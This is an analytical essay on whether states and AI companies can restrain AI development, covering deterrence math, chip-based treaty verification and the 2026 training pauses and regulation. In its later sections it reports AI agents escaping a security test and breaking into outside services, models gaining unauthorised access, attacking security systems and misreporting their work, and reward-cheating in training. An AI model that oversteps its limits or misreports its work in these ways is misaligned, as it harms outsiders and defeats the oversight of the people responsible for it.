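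An invented example shows how dangerous the errors could be. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would notice 80% of the time if it were, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. When they raise an alarm, the chance that it is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

If losing the race would do the government 1,000 units of harm and attacking would do it 100, the government does better to attack whenever it thinks the danger is above 10%. It would therefore act on the alarm, even though seven alarms in ten are false. Its rival can make the same calculation and may decide to strike first.

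*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a sabotage regime would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build. It also warns that such a regime could escalate to nuclear war, but finds a similar risk in an unrestrained race. The regime would, however, allow more time to solve the technical problems of controlling advanced AI.

Defenders of the proposal reply that states will have a reason to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. That possibility would give its rivals good reason to act early.

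The nuclear record gives this proposal only limited support. Israel's attack on Osiraq seems to have made Iraq want a bomb more. A computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. All the successful attacks were on states without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Today, China or the United States could answer an attack on one of its data centres with nuclear missiles.

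Some strategists want to reduce the fear that would lead to such attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, much as submarines let the nuclear powers withstand a first strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance, noting that great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars. In the example, resilience reduces the 1,000 units that a government expects to lose. If that loss fell to 300, a 30% chance of danger would no longer justify an attack that meant losing 100.

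A threat of sabotage, like a threat of sanctions, needs a believable promise to hold back if the other side cooperates. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. One of its more speculative ideas is for the United States to build AI systems or weapons that would automatically degrade if the country broke its promise. But, as the paper notes, the United States could train new systems without the mechanism, so someone would still have to check that it had not.

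### What inspectors could see

Almost all of the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track these chips as they track enriched uranium. Supply controls have worked before. Scharre and Lamberth describe how, in 2020, the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them. They warn that such controls can also push the target to build its own industry.

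The comparison with uranium is limited because weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model also run harmless services. Korzekwa points out in his AI Impacts essay that anyone can recognise a half-built nuclear power plant, but a data centre training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) nevertheless finds plausible similarities between the two problems. In both cases, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and count dual-use equipment across a whole country. According to the paper, states would accept only less costly inspection for AI because they gave its dangers a low priority, though this might change.

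Software is harder to inspect than equipment. A missile that chooses its own target can look identical to one that does not, and a government could update the software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things outsiders can see, such as the size of a drone or how an unmanned ship behaves near other vessels. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, however they are controlled. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

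In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that centres on controlling chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train by outside estimates, or 20 times the limit. Existing models would stay in use. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring.

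A rough calculation shows why the draft sets the limit on clusters so low. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and a year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Sixteen chips hidden in a basement could therefore do

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³

calculations in a year. They would need five years to reach the treaty's limit and about a century to train a model like GPT-4.

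Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after four years training a model like GPT-4 would take 1/81 as much, and the hidden chips could do it in about 15 months. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to check, because ideas leave no trace that a satellite can see. Heninger thinks the problem would shrink under a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries, and algorithms would improve more slowly.

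MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Its draft treaty also cannot recover models that people have already copied, though those copies would be no more capable than the models the treaty lets everyone keep.

### What the public and researchers think

Most people in the United States are wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned that poll, campaigns for a ban, and the question included proof of safety as a condition without mentioning the downsides of waiting.

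AI researchers are divided over how dangerous AI is and how fast it should progress. In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But while about 35% wanted progress to be slower than it was, 38% wanted it to be faster.

This division makes a taboo on research unlikely for now. Climate scientists could discourage research on geoengineering while the field was still tiny. Korzekwa doubts that this would work for AI, where many people have already built careers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should take on the more limited task of helping to lead efforts to control military AI.

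A norm against a particular use has better prospects. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* observes that humanitarian campaigns, such as the one against landmines, have succeeded by making the victims visible. States rarely ban a weapon before it has harmed anyone. The main exception is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, a narrow ban that let armies keep lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up very little.

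People may not feel even the instinctive disgust toward AI that they feel toward poison. In Allison and colleagues' experiment, Americans approved of a cyberattack at least as much as a conventional strike. If they feel the same about cyberattacks carried out by AI, stigma will do little to prevent them.

### Two lists of criteria

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked for features that affect how willing states are to restrict a weapon. He found that states resist limits on weapons that are effective, widely deployed or disruptive to the existing balance of power, and on weapons that cause ordinary wounds, which army doctors know how to treat. Limits are easier to win on weapons that are notorious with the public, and novelty has a mixed record.

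Scharre and Lamberth build on his list. They ask whether states would want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. They then ask whether a limit could work, which depends on whether the line is clear, states can obey it in practice, they can check on each other, and only a few of them need to agree.

In the table, +1 means a feature favours a complete ban, −1 means it counts against one, and 0 means it is mixed or does not apply. The scores are rough judgements. The table includes gas and nuclear weapons to test the method.

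| Criterion | Gas | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Drones that choose targets | AI control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts: effectiveness | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Watts: novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watts: deployment | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Watts: type of wound | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Watts: disruptiveness | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Watts: notoriety | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
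| **Total, Watts** | **+3** | **−1** | **−3** | **−2** | **+4** |
| Scharre and Lamberth: military value | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Scharre and Lamberth: horribleness | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Scharre and Lamberth: clear line | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scharre and Lamberth: ability to obey | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Scharre and Lamberth: ability to check | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scharre and Lamberth: few states needed | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
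| **Total, Scharre and Lamberth** | **+3** | **+4** | **+1** | **−5** | **+3** |

Frontier AI gets 0 for notoriety because people fear it but also use it every day. It gets 0 for a clear line because a limit on calculations is precise but measures danger only indirectly. Drones score badly on the ability to obey because an army whose signals are jammed has a strong reason to let its drones choose their own targets.

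The second total wrongly ranks a complete nuclear ban above a ban on gas, since states have destroyed their declared gas but kept their nuclear weapons. The mistake comes from counting every feature equally, whereas both works treat effectiveness as the most important consideration. If military value counts three times, gas scores +5, nuclear weapons +2, frontier AI −1, drones −7 and AI launch control +5. That order is more believable, though two known cases are far too few to establish the right weight.

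Watts adds that states can sometimes limit how a weapon is used even when they cannot ban it. Scharre and Lamberth similarly consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think states could agree to restrict particular uses. Watts also notes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than anything on his list. His criteria do not fit civilian products well, but the ban on emotion recognition at work suggests that low value makes civilian products easier to restrict too.

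### A cheap ban and a costly one

Nuclear powers lose little by agreeing never to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Their submarines can survive a first strike, so they do not need a machine's speed to retaliate, and few leaders want to hand over the decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of it. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might value automation more. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order after such an attack, although it reportedly kept a few officers involved.

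Nobody outside a country can easily see whether it is keeping this promise, as Scharre and Lamberth note. The large data centres needed for frontier training are much more visible. But visibility has to be weighed against the gain from cheating. If others detect a violation with probability *d* and respond in a way that costs the violator *P*, a state cheats when

*V* > *d* × *P*.

Suppose that AI launch control is worth 1 unit and that others have a 10% chance of detecting it. Any penalty above 10 units then deters cheating. If secret frontier training is worth 100 units and others have an 80% chance of detecting it, the penalty must be above 125 units. Enforcing a halt on frontier training therefore takes a penalty more than 12 times as large, even though cheating is eight times as likely to be detected.

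The value of 100 assumes that the new system would obey its owner. If a government believed there was a 10% chance of losing control of the system, and that this would do 2,000 units of harm, the expected loss would be 200 and *V* would fall to −100. The government would then stop without any treaty, as the United States did with biological weapons. A halt may therefore depend less on inspectors than on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe that the next system would endanger the country that built it.

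An agreement on nuclear launch could prevent an accident and might make later agreements easier, though it would not show that states can give up something they badly want. Each of the six humanitarian treaties that Project Ploughshares examined followed an earlier, weaker agreement. Narrow limits can also be easier to verify. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares a rule that an AI weapon may never strike first with a rule that it may not operate outside a certain area. To obey the first-strike rule, the weapon must determine who started a conflict, while the other rule requires it only to determine its own location.

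### Four readings of the record

Devereaux's argument about gas has a gloomy implication for AI. If great powers ban only what they have no use for, they will not ban frontier models. The history of the medieval crossbow supports his argument. Popes condemned using the weapon against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but it was widely used by the end of the 12th century.

Japan is a partial exception. In 1607 its new rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. They approved almost no orders except their own and paid the gunsmiths salaries whether or not they made guns. Scharre and Lamberth consider this one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever, because guns remained rare in Japan for about 250 years. The shoguns controlled a few suppliers of a useful weapon, much as governments might control chip makers. But they had just ended a long civil war and had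 no strong rival nearby. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan could not defend itself, and it rearmed soon afterwards.

Taiwan, too, gave up a weapon it wanted, because a much stronger ally insisted. The United States and China today, by contrast, each have a strong rival, and no outside power can force either to stop developing frontier AI. Devereaux's view is therefore a good guide to what they would do if they saw the technology as an ordinary advantage, but less so if they came to see it as a danger to themselves.

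Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, thinks a long pause in AI development could be undramatic. He writes that someone told in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun from then on would open in the United States until 2023 might have predicted a war or a police state, but the cause was a regulator that kept adding rules. He argues that stopping AI wouldn't take a global police state, as some critics claim, because innovation clusters in a few places and usually doesn't move abroad when regulation crushes it. He admits that AI researchers can work remotely, software is easy to send, and powerful AI might greatly benefit whoever adopts it.

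The weapons record supports this argument less well than the civilian record does. No country gained a military advantage over the United States by building more power stations, so American regulators could be strict without endangering national security. Security was at stake in biological weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its research after the United States stopped. Heninger's argument works best for civilian AI products and for countries that are not trying to lead the field. It could apply to frontier models if the United States and China regulated them at the same time.

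Maas's Verfassungsblog essay is more qualified, arguing that the history of abandoned technologies should temper pessimism about restraint, but that three conditions that helped restraint in the past are weak or missing for AI. Some abandoned projects needed years of work with an uncertain result and nothing useful to sell along the way. Some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Others faced strong public aversion.

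Nuclear weapons fit Maas's first point well. Sweden's long research had produced no bomb, so it gave up little by stopping. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improved model and use the revenue to pay for the next. Maas suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties, for example by influencing how policymakers see AI or by redirecting investment in the hardware it depends on. The threat of American sanctions seems to have worked in a similar way, by making governments less inclined to start nuclear programmes.

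Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, raises a problem for every hopeful comparison. With most past technologies, the danger grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as risky as one. But he writes that a single powerful AI system might pose a risk to the whole world. Controls as successful as those on nuclear power would then be inadequate.

Suppose 20 developers are each 95% likely to obey a ban. On average only one breaks it, which would count as a great success for most treaties. But the chance that all 20 obey is

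0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

so there is a 64% chance of at least one violation. By this standard, most of the record looks worse. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons may have discouraged many governments, but North Korea and the Soviet Union still got their weapons. The world survived because possessing a weapon is not the same as using it, and because other states could still deter its owners. A system that its own developer could not control would offer neither safeguard.

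Korzekwa is not sure AI will turn out this way. If it does, a ban that eventually fails could still be worth having, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control such a system before someone builds one.

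## What has made AI developers and governments hold back so far

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI also decided not to release a model it had planned to launch in October. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to look responsible. The decision rule still helps, because a company that stops when a technology is hurting it has not given up anything it wanted.

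| When (2026) | Developer | What it gave up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Nothing: it withdrew a promise to pause | Does not apply |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
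| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote in the original policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

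Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that the old policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still think Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky is right about the text, but the exception meant those commitments could restrain Anthropic only while its rivals were restrained too.

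A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its competitors and removes little of the danger. If four developers pose equal danger, one that pauses removes at most a quarter of it, and less if the extra revenue helps the other three move faster. Similarly, the countries that left the landmine treaty when war with Russia seemed more likely had decided that they could not safely accept a limit their rival did not share.

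Anthropic revised the policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. An April revision let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Outside review makes dangers harder to hide but does not oblige the company to stop.

### Training pauses after the break-ins

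In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

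Both companies then paused part of their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks and also suspended some security tests. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some of those environments were still paused at the end of August, pending a manual review or better monitoring.

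Neither company stopped altogether. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, and Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the time it announced its pauses. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Fable's training had probably finished some time earlier. The post describes the pause in security tests as relatively minor and the pause in training environments as possibly a much bigger sacrifice.

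Both companies wanted to train, and nothing physical prevented them. But pausing may have been in their own interest. Let *c* be the cost of a day's delay, *t* the number of days, Δ*p* the amount by which repairs reduce the chance of another serious break-in, and *H* what such a break-in would cost the company. A pause pays for itself when

*c* × *t* < Δ*p* × *H*.

Suppose each day of delay costs a company $20 million, and repairs would reduce the chance of a $5 billion loss from a break-in from 12% to 2%. The repairs would save the company an expected $500 million (0.10 × $5 billion). If they require a two-week pause, which costs $280 million, the company should pause even if it cares only about profit. If they require a five-week pause, the $700 million cost exceeds the savings, and it should not pause on those grounds. Financial self-interest can therefore explain pauses of a few weeks,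 but not a long halt.

*H* includes the expected legal penalty and the stigma. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, Florida's attorney general has been suing OpenAI since June, and a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the autumn. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company therefore had legal reasons to be careful even without a law written for frontier AI.

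The companies also had a practical reason to hold back. Fortune (2026) reports that both traced part of the problem to their training environments, where a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating or by taking harmful actions. More training in a faulty environment could make the model worse. Much of what the two companies did that summer resembles a factory stopping its production line to fix a machine, which is not restraint in the sense used for weapons.

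### When a company's own rule takes effect

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, fits the factory comparison less well. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

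If that is accurate, a written policy changed what a company did before the model had harmed anyone. This is better evidence that self-imposed rules can work than anything in the history of Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI gave up little by following the Astra rule. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the warning. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause with no obvious end. OpenAI also wrote the rule itself and judged when it had met the conditions.

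The delay seems to have helped. In tests modelled on the July break-in, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). However, OpenAI designed and ran these tests, and Astra might behave differently outside them.

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The company again paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out and then repaired the weaknesses they found. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. The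 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Together, OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and they covered only part of its work. Its new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that watching a model at work takes about 20% as much computing as running it. The same hardware can then do only

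1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much of the monitored work, a loss of about 17%. Over a year, that is like giving up 61 days of the computing used for that work. Companies rarely get headlines for monitoring, but it continues after the training restarts.

### Was GPT-6.1 Astra too dangerous or just defective?

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The new model wrote better and gave up less often on complex tasks, but it was worse at staying within users' limits and at accurately reporting what it had done (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI said the decision was separate from its September training pause.

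In the terms used for weapons, OpenAI developed and possessed this model but did not release it. Whether that was restraint depends largely on whom the model's faults would have harmed.

Suppose a customer values a completed task at $10 with the new model and $9 with the old one. In one task in 200, the new model does something unauthorised that causes $400 of damage. If the customer bears all of it, the expected loss is $2 a task, and the new model is worth $8. Customers would prefer the old one, so the new model is a defective product. If $300 of the damage instead falls on outsiders, the customer's expected loss drops to 50 cents, the new model is worth $9.50, and OpenAI could sell it at a profit. Holding it back would then be restraint, unless the company expected the outsiders to sue.

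GPT-6.1 Astra had both kinds of fault. A model that misreports its own work harms the person paying for it, and one that uses outside services without permission can also harm people who never chose to use it. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, explained the decision to shelve the model by saying that "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). People who obey a taboo in the strict sense do not talk about trade-offs, so her explanation suggests that OpenAI was not following one.

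Practical failure is probably the main explanation. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the improvement over Astra by holding back the new release, whose underlying model it hopes to reuse in later products. After the summer's break-ins, another incident would also have done the company more legal and political harm. The same faults might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

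OpenAI's limits on the original Astra are a better example of restraint, because the company held back the model's most advanced hacking abilities even though they worked well and many security professionals would presumably have paid for them. It opened them only to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. The main danger was to the targets of attacks, not to paying customers, though OpenAI may still have feared lawsuits and a backlash.

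### Calls to slow down

In July, employees at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

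The first step, admitting evaluators, is the only one a company can take by itself. It costs money and risks embarrassment, but it slows training only if the evaluators can order a halt or the company decides to act on what they find. Companies would give up much more by coordinating, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down alone.

Their position is consistent with the change in Anthropic's policy, because a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. If each of two companies would gain 10 units from a shared slowdown but lose 30 by slowing alone, both will praise the idea but keep going until they trust each other or someone enforces a rule.

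Public statements like these could become a norm, since employees and journalists can hold executives to them. So far they are weak evidence that such a norm exists. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training less than three weeks after Altman endorsed the essay, although by then it had made the repairs it had stopped for.

### Which rules bind?

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

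All these developers must have a policy for respecting copyright and must document their models, although some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duty. Developers of the riskiest models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These extra duties apply even to models released under an open licence. The Act does not cap how capable a model may be.

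| Measure | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Yes | Commission can enforce them | 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Yes | In force since 2 December | 7% of world turnover or €35 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Civil fines |
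| Schatz–Warner bill in the US Senate | Only if it becomes law | Introduced on 24 September | $250,000 per violation per day |
| White House accord | No | Six companies have signed | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No | Announced in November | None |

The Commission's first step was to ask more than 30 companies for information about safety, security and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September, while Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) dates them to late August and adds that Chinese companies also received them. Officials were reviewing the answers in October, and the requests were not findings that any company had broken the law.

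Losing access to the European market could hurt a developer more than a fine. Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of €30 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU, and expects to earn €2 billion by releasing a model that breaks the rules. The largest fine is €900 million. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is €270 million, and the company goes ahead. If the Commission would also shut it out of the market for a year, the expected loss rises to

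0.3 × (€0.9 billion + €6 billion) = €2.07 billion,

which is just enough to deter it. The Commission would have to be willing to take a popular product away from millions of Europeans, so a company may doubt the threat.

These powers had no obvious effect on the summer's pauses. In its August account, OpenAI attributes its pause to the break-in and Astra's test results, and mentions no law. Companies may not want to admit that they fear regulators, but the break-ins alone are enough to explain the timing.

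The EU's newest ban covers apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Devereaux would expect this kind of ban to succeed, because the victims are easy to identify, the stigma is strong, and the largest developers lose little by obeying. The maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is more than twice that for breaking the rules on frontier models, where developers have far more to gain.

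American rules are weaker or have not yet taken effect. New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The Senate bill would create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Its maximum fine for one violation lasting a whole year would be

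365 × $250,000 ≈ $91 million,

about a tenth of the European fine in the example.

President Trump prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so it adds nothing to *L*. It does add something to *S*, because the signatories could be embarrassed if an auditor exposed a failure.

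### Washington and Beijing

Trump has said that he does not want to slow AI down. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he also called AI almost entirely positive but admitted that some parts of it needed great care. In September he had explained his reluctance to add new guardrails as a wish to preserve American leadership.

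Trump has nevertheless agreed to talk to China about the dangers. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which promised another exchange no later than November. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

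Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, China reported a promise of closer cooperation, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments still had to settle the details of the warning channel.

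Bessent counted an understanding with Xi about military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major operation should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a commander could launch an operation and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. It goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear launch, but leaders give up almost as little by accepting it, since few of them want a machine to start a war for them. Neither side has said how the other could check its compliance.

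The American government has restricted China's AI much more than America's own. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These controls are binding and reduce American chip makers' sales, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will be much less able to limit Chinese AI by controlling the supply of chips.
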